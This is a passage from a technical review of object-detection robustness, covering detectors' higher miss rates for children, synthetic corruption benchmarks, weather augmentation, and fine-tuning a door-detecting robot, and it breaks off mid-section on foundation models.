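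Shrinking the image, as in SNIP, can help when an object appears too large but is still entirely in the frame. It cannot restore parts outside the frame. Training on close-up images might teach a detector to recognise a chair from its seat or legs, but a plain surface that fills the image could belong to many objects.

Choi and colleagues' remedy is to remember the label from a better distance. The robot stores each object's position and label. When a new label conflicts with the stored one, it keeps the label with the higher score:

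score = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × (distance − 0.8) ÷ 2.2

The formula uses distance in metres and is designed for distances from 0.8 to 3 metres. A "chair" label with a confidence of 0.724 at 3 metres scores 0.89. A "traffic light" label with a confidence of 0.973 at 1 metre scores 0.44, so the robot keeps "chair".

The method kept the right label in the example images, but the researchers report no error rates. It would also keep a wrong label assigned at 3 metres, and it cannot help if the robot first sees the object from close up, for example after turning a corner. But to avoid a collision, a robot needs to know how far away an object is more than what it is. A depth camera can measure that distance even when the label is wrong.

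### Why detectors miss more children

Children appear smaller than adults at the same distance, and detectors miss them more often. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street images from four collections. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or no occlusion.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
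|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The detectors' average miss rate is 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The two detectors that missed the fewest people had the largest relative gap and were about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. At night, the average miss rate was 63% for children and 38% for adults, though the night images contained only about 70 children.

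Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because of their size, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults of the same pixel height, so their results do not show how much of the gap size explains.

Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and 5.2% of adults. If only size in the image caused this gap, adults with the same mix of sizes as the children would also have a miss rate of 26%. Those adults could then make up at most a fifth of all adults, even if the detector found all the rest. Street images usually contain many distant adults, who appear as small as nearby children, so size alone probably does not explain the gap.

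An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), also points to causes other than small size. It used only people who were near the camera and mostly visible, to reduce the effect of small boxes. Across 33 detection methods, the miss rate was still 1.3 times as high for children as for adults on average, and all 24 of the best methods missed children more often. The photographs showed only about 40 children and were not taken from cars, and most of the methods are now outdated.

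Brandão suggests two explanations besides size. Children run, bend down and sit more often than adults, so their poses vary more. Children are also rarer in training images, partly because they are at school for much of the day. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) adds that standard datasets lack age labels, so developers cannot easily check how many children their training images contain.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found poor detection of children in a driving simulation, while gender and skin tone made little difference. It grouped the results by distance, but this does not remove the effect of size, because a child of 1.1 metres is only 65% as tall in the image as an adult of 1.7 metres at the same distance.

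A better test would compare people of equal pixel height, such as a child at 20 metres and an adult at 31. If the gap between children and adults disappeared, a sharper camera or a larger input image could help the detector find children farther away. If it remained, developers would need more training images of children, which privacy rules in some countries make hard to collect.

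## Altering training images: the corruption benchmarks

Developers who lack images of snow, fog or night streets can use software to simulate these conditions in images they already have. The boxes that people drew around cars and pedestrians usually still fit. Researchers use such corruptions both to test detectors and to train them. Training on altered images recovers part of the accuracy that detectors lose to corruption, but often less of it on real images than on synthetic ones.

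### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built the first widely used corruption benchmark for detectors. They took 15 corruptions that other researchers had designed for image classifiers:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
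| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The benchmark applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, so every test image yields 75 altered copies. It covers PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The researchers ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector handles changes that were not in its training data.

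The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), the average AP over all corruptions and severities. Dividing it by the AP on clean images gives the relative performance (rPC):

mPC = average over corruptions of (average AP over the five severities)

rPC = mPC ÷ clean AP

In this invented example with only two corruptions, the detector has a clean AP of 40.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
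|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 36 | 34 | 31 | 27 | 22 | 30 |
| Noise | 28 | 22 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 15 |

The mPC is (30 + 15) ÷ 2 = 22.5 and the rPC is 22.5 ÷ 40 = 56%. The average does not show that the detector is almost useless in heavy noise.

When images were corrupted, a standard Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. PASCAL VOC also uses a more lenient score, which requires an IoU of only 0.5.

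The size of the pixel change did not predict the loss of accuracy. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave most local patterns intact, and they lowered detectors' accuracy fairly little. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but lowered accuracy a lot, probably because a detector's early filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels.

A better feature network (the layers that turn pixels into feature maps) helped as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. Replacing Faster R-CNN's feature network with a much larger one raised clean AP on COCO from 36.3 to 41.3 and mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. Cascade R-CNN instead improves the later layers that predict boxes, which cannot use information the feature network has already lost. It gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones.

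### Repainting the training images

To make detectors more robust, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to give the training images the textures of randomly chosen paintings. They trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on the stylised images, and on both sets combined.

| Benchmark | Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | original | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
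| PASCAL VOC | stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | original | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| COCO | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes | original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes | stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Cityscapes | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both sets gave the highest mPC on all three benchmarks. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on COCO and by a negligible amount on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. Training on stylised images alone reduced clean accuracy far more, by up to 14.8 points.

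The COCO results also show why rPC can be misleading. The detector trained only on stylised images keeps 66% of its clean score, more than either of the others, but its clean score is so much lower than theirs that it also has the lowest score on corrupted images.

The usual explanation for the gain is that ordinary training favours texture over shape. If most cars in the training images have smooth, shiny paint, weights that respond to shiny paint lower the loss. Noise and blur destroy this texture before they destroy the outline of a car. Repainting gives a car the brushstrokes of a random picture, so texture no longer predicts the label and the detector has to rely more on shape. An earlier experiment on classifiers supports this explanation, but Michaelis and colleagues did not measure whether their detectors used shape more. The stylised copies may also have helped by making the training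 set more varied.

The researchers then tested detectors on Cityscapes images to which other researchers had added fog using a realistic physical model. The table gives the fog's density as visibility, calculated with the earlier formula for contrast in fog.

| Visibility | AP, original training images | AP, original and stylised |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| 600 m | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| 300 m | 25.1 | 29.9 |
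| 150 m | 18.7 | 26.2 |

In the densest fog, adding stylised images to the training set recovered 42% of the lost accuracy. It helped much less with real darkness. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, a detector trained on daytime images had an AP of 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding stylised images raised the night AP to 22.5, recovering 12% of the loss. The AP on real snowy images rose from 23.6 to 24.2. Real rain hardly affected either detector, but many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads.

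### Real weather without augmentation

To judge what augmentation adds, developers need to know how current detectors perform in real bad weather without it. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a collection of real driving images recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on clear BDD100K images and the percentage by which it fell in each condition.

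| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, but YOLO11m had a higher average mAP in bad conditions (0.509 compared with 0.450). DETR's low score on clear images suggests that the training settings did not suit it, so its result is weak evidence about transformers in general.

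The night figures overstate the loss for the most common objects. The mAP gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, but the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's AP for trucks fell by 91%. For cars and people alone, its average AP fell by 27%, half the reported figure. That loss is still serious, because YOLO11m missed 64% of the people at night, compared with 45% in clear images. About three quarters of its "person" boxes were correct in both cases.

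Mahin and colleagues did not test the detectors on ACDC's clear images, so their figures combine the effect of weather with the effect of different streets and cameras. Their finding of no loss in fog is especially doubtful. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, found that objects in ACDC's bad-weather images are larger on average than those in its clear images. Even a detector they had trained on all the conditions scored higher in fog (53.0) than in clear weather (32.3), so the foggy images may simply contain easier objects.

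Mahin and colleagues deliberately used no synthetic weather or other adaptation in training. Their results give a baseline for augmentation but cannot show how much it would help.

### Darkened training images and real dark photographs

Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023) tested augmentation on real images in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*. They first altered COCO test images and measured how much mAP four detectors lost. Blur lowered mAP by 6 to 11 points, while tripling the brightness and degrading the pixels each lowered it by 9 to 14 points. Cutting the brightness to a fifth lowered it by only 3 to 5 points.

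In the ablation (a set of runs that change one part of the training at a time), the researchers darkened 20%, 50% or 70% of the training images, then tested the detectors on ExDark's real low-light photographs. The table gives the mAP.

| Detector | No darkened images | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-ResNet-101 | 51.9 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
| DETR-ResNet-50 | 48.3 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 66.9 |
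| YOLOv4 | 49.5 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 32.5 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 56.7 |

The gains of 13 to 25 points are far larger than the one point that stylised images added at night, but darkening may not explain all of the improvement. The scores in the "no darkened images" column appear to come from the original detectors, while the other scores come from detectors that had further training. When 70% of the training images were darkened, all four detectors also improved by 1 to 5 points on ordinary COCO images, which darkening alone would hardly explain. A fairer comparison would give the original detectors the same amount of extra training on unaltered images.

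The results also show that synthetic darkening is mild. The original detectors lost at most 5 points on darkened COCO images, but scored 14 to 32 points lower on ExDark than on COCO. COCO and ExDark differ in more than light, but darkening alone also leaves out the noise of a real night image, as the photon calculations showed.

### Whether training on one condition helps with another

Premakumara and colleagues varied only brightness in their ablation, so it cannot show whether training on darkened images also helps detectors handle blur or snow. Michaelis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on classifiers in which fine-tuning on one type of corruption did not improve performance on other types.

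Results on real weather are more mixed. Shapiro and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on ACDC's clear images plus real images of one other condition, then tested it on each condition. The table gives the AP.

| Images added to the clear ones | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 |
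| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| All four | 53.0 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 47.0 |

In rain, snow and darkness, the detector did best after training on images of the same condition. In fog, rain and snow images helped more than fog images did. At night, training on daytime images of fog, rain or snow led to about the same score, roughly 3 points below the score with real night images.

Shapiro and colleagues repeated the test with synthetic fog, rain and night images. This time, training on the matching condition never gave the best result. Synthetic night images helped most in fog, synthetic fog in rain, and synthetic rain at night. Most of the differences are small, but the pattern suggests that the synthetic images helped by adding general variety rather than by training the detector on the appearance of fog or night.

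Stylised images and PixMix's abstract patterns also add general variety to the training data. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, both improved detection of objects in new weather and behind pasted obstacles, though neither imitates weather or obstacles. A developer who does not know which conditions a car will meet may therefore gain more from broad random variation than from carefully simulating one condition.

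### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real performance

Even if synthetic images are imperfect for training, they might still show which model will perform best on a real street. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They trained many models on Cityscapes, scored them on corrupted Cityscapes images and on real ACDC images, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

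| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

A model's average score over many corruptions predicts its real-world performance fairly well, but this may be partly because generally better models tend to score higher on every kind of image. The correlation also applies only to how models rank, so a developer could not use it to estimate how many pedestrians a car will miss in fog.

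Synthetic fog scores account for only about 12% (0.349²) of the variation in models' performance in real fog. The benchmark's fog covers near and far objects alike, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its weak link with night performance is expected. Synthetic snow gave the best prediction, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person.

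No comparable test exists for a large set of detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 61 detectors but tests them only on synthetic corruptions. It reports each detector's worst score across the corruptions, which would reveal the failure on noisy images that the average hid in the example above. Newer detectors have improved more on clean images than on corrupted ones. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), which compares simple filters with modern image generators, warns that behaviour on synthetic images may not predict behaviour on real ones.

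### Generating bad weather with diffusion models

Simple filters darken a whole image or draw white streaks across it. A diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, can also redraw the wet road and its reflections. Shapiro and colleagues, who work at Bosch, combined such a model with a driving simulator:

1. The simulator draws the same traffic scene in clear weather and in fog, rain or darkness.
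2. A diffusion model redraws the simulated images to make them look more like photographs. It can also add snow, which the simulator lacks.
3. Software blends each redrawn image with the simulated original.
4. A translation network learns from these pairs to turn real clear photographs into bad-weather ones, which keep their original labels.

They also tried the method without the diffusion model in step 2. The table gives the AP of a detector on real ACDC images, averaged over five training runs.

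| Images added to the clear ones | Night | All conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple filters | 22.0 | 32.5 |
| Translation, no diffusion | 22.1 | 33.0 |
| Translation with diffusion (ControlNet) | 21.5 | 32.3 |
| Translation with diffusion (ALDM) | 20.8 | 32.2 |
| Real bad-weather images | 25.6 | 36.4 |

The elaborate method beat simple filters only when it left out diffusion, and then by half a point. Real images added another 3.4 points. Training on simulated images rather than translated photographs gave an AP of 29.9. Adding images from one of the diffusion models lowered it to 20.6.

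Diffusion models can alter or invent objects, and the one that Shapiro and colleagues used most had trouble with people on bicycles. When they blended diffusion images with the simulator's originals, they therefore took 90% of each pixel's value from the diffusion model for buildings and sky, but only 30% for pedestrians and 10% for cars. This kept the objects a detector has to find mostly as the simulator had rendered them.

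*FrozenDrive* (2026) describes a diffusion model that redraws real driving scenes from nuScenes as night or rain while preserving their geometry. A driving model trained with its images did better at night in three-dimensional detection, mapping and planning than models trained with images from simple filters or two rival generators. However, the test used only 12 night scenes and did not compare adding the generated images with adding the same number of real night images.

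*AutoWeather4D* (2026) presents a system for changing the weather in driving videos. It describes tyre splash as one of the effects that remain difficult to generate. The system also has to balance heavy fog against preserving distant parts of the scene.

### Realistic fog and useful fog

Fog is easier to simulate because its physics is simple. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimate the distance d to the surface behind each pixel and then mix the pixel's value with that of the fog:

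foggy pixel = clear pixel × t + fog colour × (1 − t), where t = e^(−3d/V)

Here t is the same factor by which fog reduces contrast at a visibility V.

The researchers showed 22 people pairs of foggy street images, one made with their method and one with an older method. People chose the new fog as more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. The researchers then trained detectors on each kind of fog, fine-tuned them on real foggy images and tested them on other real foggy images.

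| Training before the real fog images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| No synthetic fog | 0.255 |
| New method, one density | 0.259 |
| New method, mixed densities | 0.272 |
| Older method | 0.279 |

The fog that people found less realistic was at least as useful for training the detector. It outperformed the new method with mixed densities by less than the variation between training runs. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge the colour and consistency of the whole scene, while a detector learns features of the objects.

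Variety in the training images mattered more than realism. In a larger experiment with up to 270,000 fogged images from Waymo's public dataset, detectors trained on five fog densities needed 25% fewer images to match those trained on one. But these tests used synthetic fog from the same software. Detectors trained only on clear images still performed best in clear weather.

Moving from synthetic to real fog was harder. The researchers had only 1,140 real foggy images for fine-tuning and testing. With the default settings, a detector trained first on synthetic fog performed worse in real fog than one trained only on real images. When the weight adjustments during fine-tuning were made ten times larger, the detector trained first on synthetic fog performed better instead, but by at most 0.012 mAP. The larger adjustments presumably helped to override what the detector had learned that applied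 only to synthetic fog.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

Augmentation saves labelling work only if the old labels still describe the altered image. Mohamed and Huang kept every original box, but at their lowest visibility of 50 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps 0.25% of its contrast. If the car and the road originally differed by 100 brightness levels, they now differ by a quarter of a level, which disappears when the software rounds the pixel values. The loss then penalises the detector for not reporting a car that is no longer in the image. The detector can reduce this penalty only by guessing from the surroundings, which could lead to false alarms on an empty road. The software has already estimated the distances, so developers could use them to remove such boxes.

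Elastic distortion, one of the 15 benchmark corruptions, shifts parts of the image, but the software leaves the bounding boxes where they were. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, warn that part of the measured performance loss therefore comes from scoring against misplaced boxes. The effect is largest for small objects, because a shift of a few pixels sharply lowers their IoU.

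Unrealistic effects can also mislead a detector during training. According to *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, software that pastes rain onto photographs ignores the scene's geometry and light and often leaves conspicuous streaks. A detector could learn to ignore those streaks without getting better at detecting objects in real rain, which also wets the road, blurs the windscreen and dims the light.

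### What the benchmarks leave out

Becker and colleagues sorted 59 degradations from three earlier collections into 12 groups by cause and visible effect. The causes are the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, and data transfer. The effects include noise, blur, weather and changes in colour. The researchers used the degradations to test several detectors on COCO.

The severity levels are not comparable. In the collection that Michaelis and colleagues used, level 1 Gaussian blur changes an image about as much as level 3 does in another collection, where level 1 changes nothing. Elastic distortion alters the image more at levels 1 and 2 than at level 3. A statement that a detector withstands "level 3 blur" therefore means little without the name of the software that produced the blur.

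The taxonomy's "occlusion" group covers coloured patches and obstructions on the lens, such as dirt and droplets. It has no category for a pedestrian behind a parked car. A droplet only hides part of the image, whereas a person standing in front of another also puts a second person's features next to the first's and can cause NMS to delete one of the two overlapping boxes. Two of the three occlusion tests may not have worked, because the measured change to the images was zero at every severity.

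The benchmarks also omit changes in object pose. The corruptions in the "geometry" group rotate, shift and distort the whole picture, but a tilted photograph of a pedestrian's front still shows the front, and no filter can calculate the side view from those pixels. Repainting has the same limit, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that style transfer did little for new poses. Developers need other tools to vary these factors, such as rendered 3D models for pose, copy-paste and erasing for occlusion, and scale jitter for size.

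The main tests also apply one degradation at a time, whereas a car on a wet night faces darkness, reflections and droplets together. Multiplying the separate losses may underestimate the combined loss, as it did for unusual poses in unusual weather. Finally, the tests score detectors on single frames. Becker and colleagues list faults that develop over time, such as flicker and a camera that keeps refocusing, but they did not test them on video.

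## Collecting more real images: a door-finding robot and tests across datasets

Real images contain the noise, reflections and awkward viewpoints that altered images only imitate, but someone has to collect and label them. In one robot study, a detector's score more than doubled with about 80 images of the building where the robot worked. Fine-tuning on a few images can also make a detector worse at finding other objects. Larger and more varied collections help detectors on new streets.

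### A robot that looks for open doors

An indoor robot must identify which doors are open before it can plan a route. In *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World*, Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to find doors in camera images and label each one open or closed. A robot driving down a corridor views most doors almost edge-on, often from far away or partly hidden. Other sensors also have limitations. A lidar that scans a single plane can hardly distinguish a closed door from a wall, and depth cameras work poorly on glass.

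The researchers trained each detector in two stages:

1. Before the robot is deployed, they train a general detector on images from other places, so that it works acceptably in any building.
2. During installation, a technician takes the robot around the building to make a map, and its camera records images. Someone labels a few of these, and fine-tuning on them produces a "qualified" detector for that building.

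For the first stage, they started with detectors trained on COCO and compared several sets of door images for further training. The largest set, about 35,000 images of artificial 3D homes, gave an mAP of only 0 to 2% in real buildings. About 3,000 real photographs, taken by people and usually showing a whole door in the centre, gave an average of 13%. A set of 5,457 images rendered from 3D scans of real homes, at the robot's height and along its likely routes, gave 17%. The photographs and scans together gave 26%. These scores count only boxes with a confidence of at least 75%, because a robot should not act on uncertain detections.

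### What 80 images of the building add

The researchers recorded 3,669 images in a teaching building, an office floor, a laboratory building and a private home. They set aside a random quarter of each building's images for testing and fine-tuned the detectors on different shares of the total. The table averages results over the four buildings and three detectors (DETR, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) for fine-tuning that started from the general detectors trained on photographs and scans.

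| Share of the building's images used | mAP | Doors found and labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 32% |
| 15% | 64% | 69% |
| 25% | 74% | 78% |
| 50% | 82% | 85% |
| 75% | 86% | 89% |

The first 15% of the images raised the mAP by 38 points, and increasing the share to 75% added only another 22. Antonazzi and colleagues say that 15% is about 80 images, which one person labelled in half an hour with a tool that copies boxes from one image to the next. Their collection averages 917 images per building, so 15% would usually be closer to 140 images, which would take about 50 minutes to label at the same speed.

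Fine-tuning on 15% of the images also increased the number of boxes on walls, cupboards and other objects that were not doors from 17 to 22 per 100 real doors, but with 75% of the images the number fell to 11. After first-stage training on scans and the first round of fine-tuning, YOLOv5 produced 3 such boxes per 100 real doors, compared with 22 for Faster R-CNN and 35 for DETR. Faster R-CNN had the highest mAP but processed 0.7 images a second on the robot's computer, while YOLOv5 processed 14.

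Images from other buildings were a poor substitute for images from the test building. When the researchers fine-tuned the detector on some buildings and tested it on a different one, a few images helped slightly, but more made it worse. To avoid manual labelling, they also had the general detector label the new images, but performance fell by about 20% because the detector was then trained on its own errors.

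One office door appeared in 60 images from a later drive. The general YOLOv5 detector found it in 2 of them, and the qualified detector identified it correctly in 52. The images therefore contained enough information to find the door, but the general detector had not learned to use it.

### Night, people in the way and a return a year later

The random split makes the main results look better than they should. The camera was on a slow robot and took one image a second, so neighbouring images are nearly identical. If the recordings are continuous and a detector trains on 75% of the images, there is a 94% chance that it trained on the image just before or just after any given test image. Even if it trains on only 15%, there is an 80% chance that it trained on an image taken within five seconds of the test image.

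Antonazzi and colleagues also tested the same detectors on new recordings. They returned to two buildings at night, had people walk close to the robot, and drove the robot down the office corridor again a year later, choosing difficult views. The table gives the mAP.

| Test images | General detector | Fine-tuned on 15% | Fine-tuned on 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching building, original recording | 33% | 63% | 85% |
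| Teaching building, night | 31% | 41% | 52% |
| Offices, original recording | 22% | 62% | 82% |
| Offices, night | 24% | 42% | 62% |
| Offices, people blocking the camera | 17% | 38% | 55% |
| Offices, a year later | 20% | 46% | 65% |

The general detectors' scores changed little when the light changed or people blocked the camera, which Antonazzi and colleagues describe as robustness, but the scores were low to begin with. The qualified detectors remained better than the general ones in these conditions but lost much of their gain, although the researchers state that they kept it. In the teaching building, fine-tuning on 15% of the images added 30 points by day and only 10 at night. The detector fine-tuned on 75% lost 33 points at night. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning "slightly" overfits the detectors to the conditions of the first recording, but that word understates a loss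 of this size.

They attribute the lower scores from a year later to the harder views, but the general detector scored almost the same on both office recordings, which suggests that the similarity between training and test images had inflated the original result. Adding night images to the fine-tuning set raised the later daytime score from 46% to 60% for the detector trained on the 15% share. These images made the set both larger and more varied, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

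A robot can tolerate many of these misses because doors stay where they are, so it can detect each one repeatedly. A car has far less time to do this with a pedestrian who steps into the road. When the researchers combined all the detections of each door by majority vote, the detector fine-tuned on 15% of the images gave the right status for 89% of the doors in the teaching building at night and 95% in the offices by day.

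### Training on one set of streets and testing on another

A car's detector has to work on streets that were not in its training images. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, trained detectors on one pedestrian dataset and tested them on another. The table gives the log-average miss rate for people at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. BGCNet, CSP and ALFNet are specialised pedestrian detectors, and the other two are general object detectors.

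| Detector | Caltech, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| ALFNet | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |

The specialised detectors' miss rates on Caltech more than doubled when the training images came from CityPersons. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose by less than half, which moved it from worst to best among the first four detectors.

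Hasan and colleagues blame poor generalisation on design choices that suit one benchmark, such as fixed proportions for pedestrian boxes. They compared two versions of an older Faster R-CNN that differed only in such adjustments. When both were trained and tested on Caltech, the adjusted version had a lower miss rate (8.7% against 12.2%). When both were trained on CityPersons, its miss rate was higher (21.1% against 17.6%). But it did better again when both were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, so the adjustments do not always harm generalisation. The feature network also explains part of the gap. Giving CSP the same network as Cascade R-CNN cut its miss rate on Caltech from 12.1% to 10.1%.

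The choice of training set mattered more than the choice of detector. Caltech has 42,782 images but only 1,273 different people, because its images are frames from video of the same scenes. CityPersons has 2,975 images and 19,238 people. Caltech's larger number of images did not make up for its smaller number of people. Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons did almost as well on Caltech as the version trained on Caltech, but when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, it had more than three times the miss rate of the version trained on CityPersons.

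Photographs from the web offer still more variety. Cascade R-CNN trained only on CrowdHuman, which has 340,000 people in 15,000 web images, had a miss rate of 3.4% on Caltech, about half that of the version trained on Caltech itself. Training on CrowdHuman instead of Caltech lowered the miss rate for heavily hidden people from 55.3% to 32.3%. But it raised the rate for people 50 to 75 pixels tall from 7.4% to 11.2%, perhaps because people in web photographs usually appear larger than people seen from a car. On CityPersons, which has more varied streets, the CrowdHuman detector had a higher miss rate than one trained on CityPersons, 15.1% against 11.2%.

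The order of training also mattered. The next table shows how Cascade R-CNN performed on CityPersons. Wider Pedestrian contains 90,000 surveillance and street images.

| Training images | Miss rate on CityPersons |
|---|---|
| CityPersons | 11.2% |
| EuroCity Persons | 10.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian, CrowdHuman and EuroCity Persons, mixed | 10.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian first, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7% |

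Training on varied images first and street images last improved detection, but mixing images of about 627,000 more people into the EuroCity training set did not. The detector trained in stages beat the one trained on CityPersons, even though it used no CityPersons images. The benefit was larger for MobileNet, a small network suited to drones and other devices with little computing power. Its miss rate fell from 19.1% when trained on EuroCity alone to 11.4% when trained on Wider Pedestrian first.

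### Natural shifts in COCO-O

Street datasets resemble each other more than they resemble images of a snowstorm. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,782 web images of COCO's 80 kinds of object in six unusual forms: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The 961 weather images, which show rain, snow and fog, matter most for navigation.

Many detectors have three parts: a backbone (the feature network), a neck that combines feature maps of different resolutions, and a head that predicts boxes and classes. The researchers changed one part of Faster R-CNN at a time. The table gives the AP, with the last column calculated from the other two.

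| Faster R-CNN version | COCO | Bad weather | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ResNet-50 backbone) | 37.4 | 25.1 | 67% |
| Best alternative neck | 37.5 | 26.9 | 72% |
| Best alternative head | 40.0 | 30.4 | 76% |
| Backbone pretrained on more images | 38.9 | 30.1 | 77% |
| PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 37.8 | 83% |

The newer backbone helped most, as Michaelis and colleagues had found with synthetic corruptions. Pretraining, or training on a large general collection before the main task, also helped. Replacing the usual 1,000-category ImageNet with a larger version of about 21,000 categories raised the weather score by 5 points and the ordinary score by only 1.5.

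Mao and colleagues also conclude that detection transformers are less robust than older designs, but that conclusion depends mainly on the artistic images. In bad weather, DETR kept 71% of its COCO score, slightly more than the standard Faster R-CNN.

To compare detectors of different quality, the researchers calculated effective robustness, the amount by which a detector's score exceeds the usual pattern:

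effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score

They estimated the factor of 0.45 from 11 older detectors. EVA, a model with about a billion weights and very large-scale pretraining, came first among 53 strong detectors. It scored 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, giving an effective robustness of 28.9. The best detector without additional training data reached 7.9.

EVA processed 0.8 images a second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 17 metres between images. YOLOv7 processed 161 a second but had an effective robustness of 6.0. Mao and colleagues also warn that the large models may have trained on images like those in COCO-O. Web collections contain many cartoons and sketches, and the paper gives no separate weather scores for the 53 detectors, so much of EVA's lead may not come from better detection in rain or fog.

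### Foundation models on roads and robots

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on huge datasets and then adapted to many tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one with 7 billion weights. Its developers left those weights unchanged and trained only a much smaller detector on its features. The combination scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, so the unusual images in COCO-O no longer lowered the score. A car's computer could hardly run a network that large on every frame.

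*DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) tested frozen DINOv3 networks on a harder robot task, finding blueberry clusters. Detection was extremely poor at every network size. The paper suggests that the berries were too small and crowded for the coarse grid of patches into which the network divides an image, or that the labels did not suit bounding boxes.

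Open-vocabulary detectors take the names of objects as text along with the image, so they can search for a new class without any training images of it. This is called zero-shot detection. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) compares one such detector, Grounding DINO, with a detector trained on clear Cityscapes images, using Cityscapes images with simulated fog to test both.

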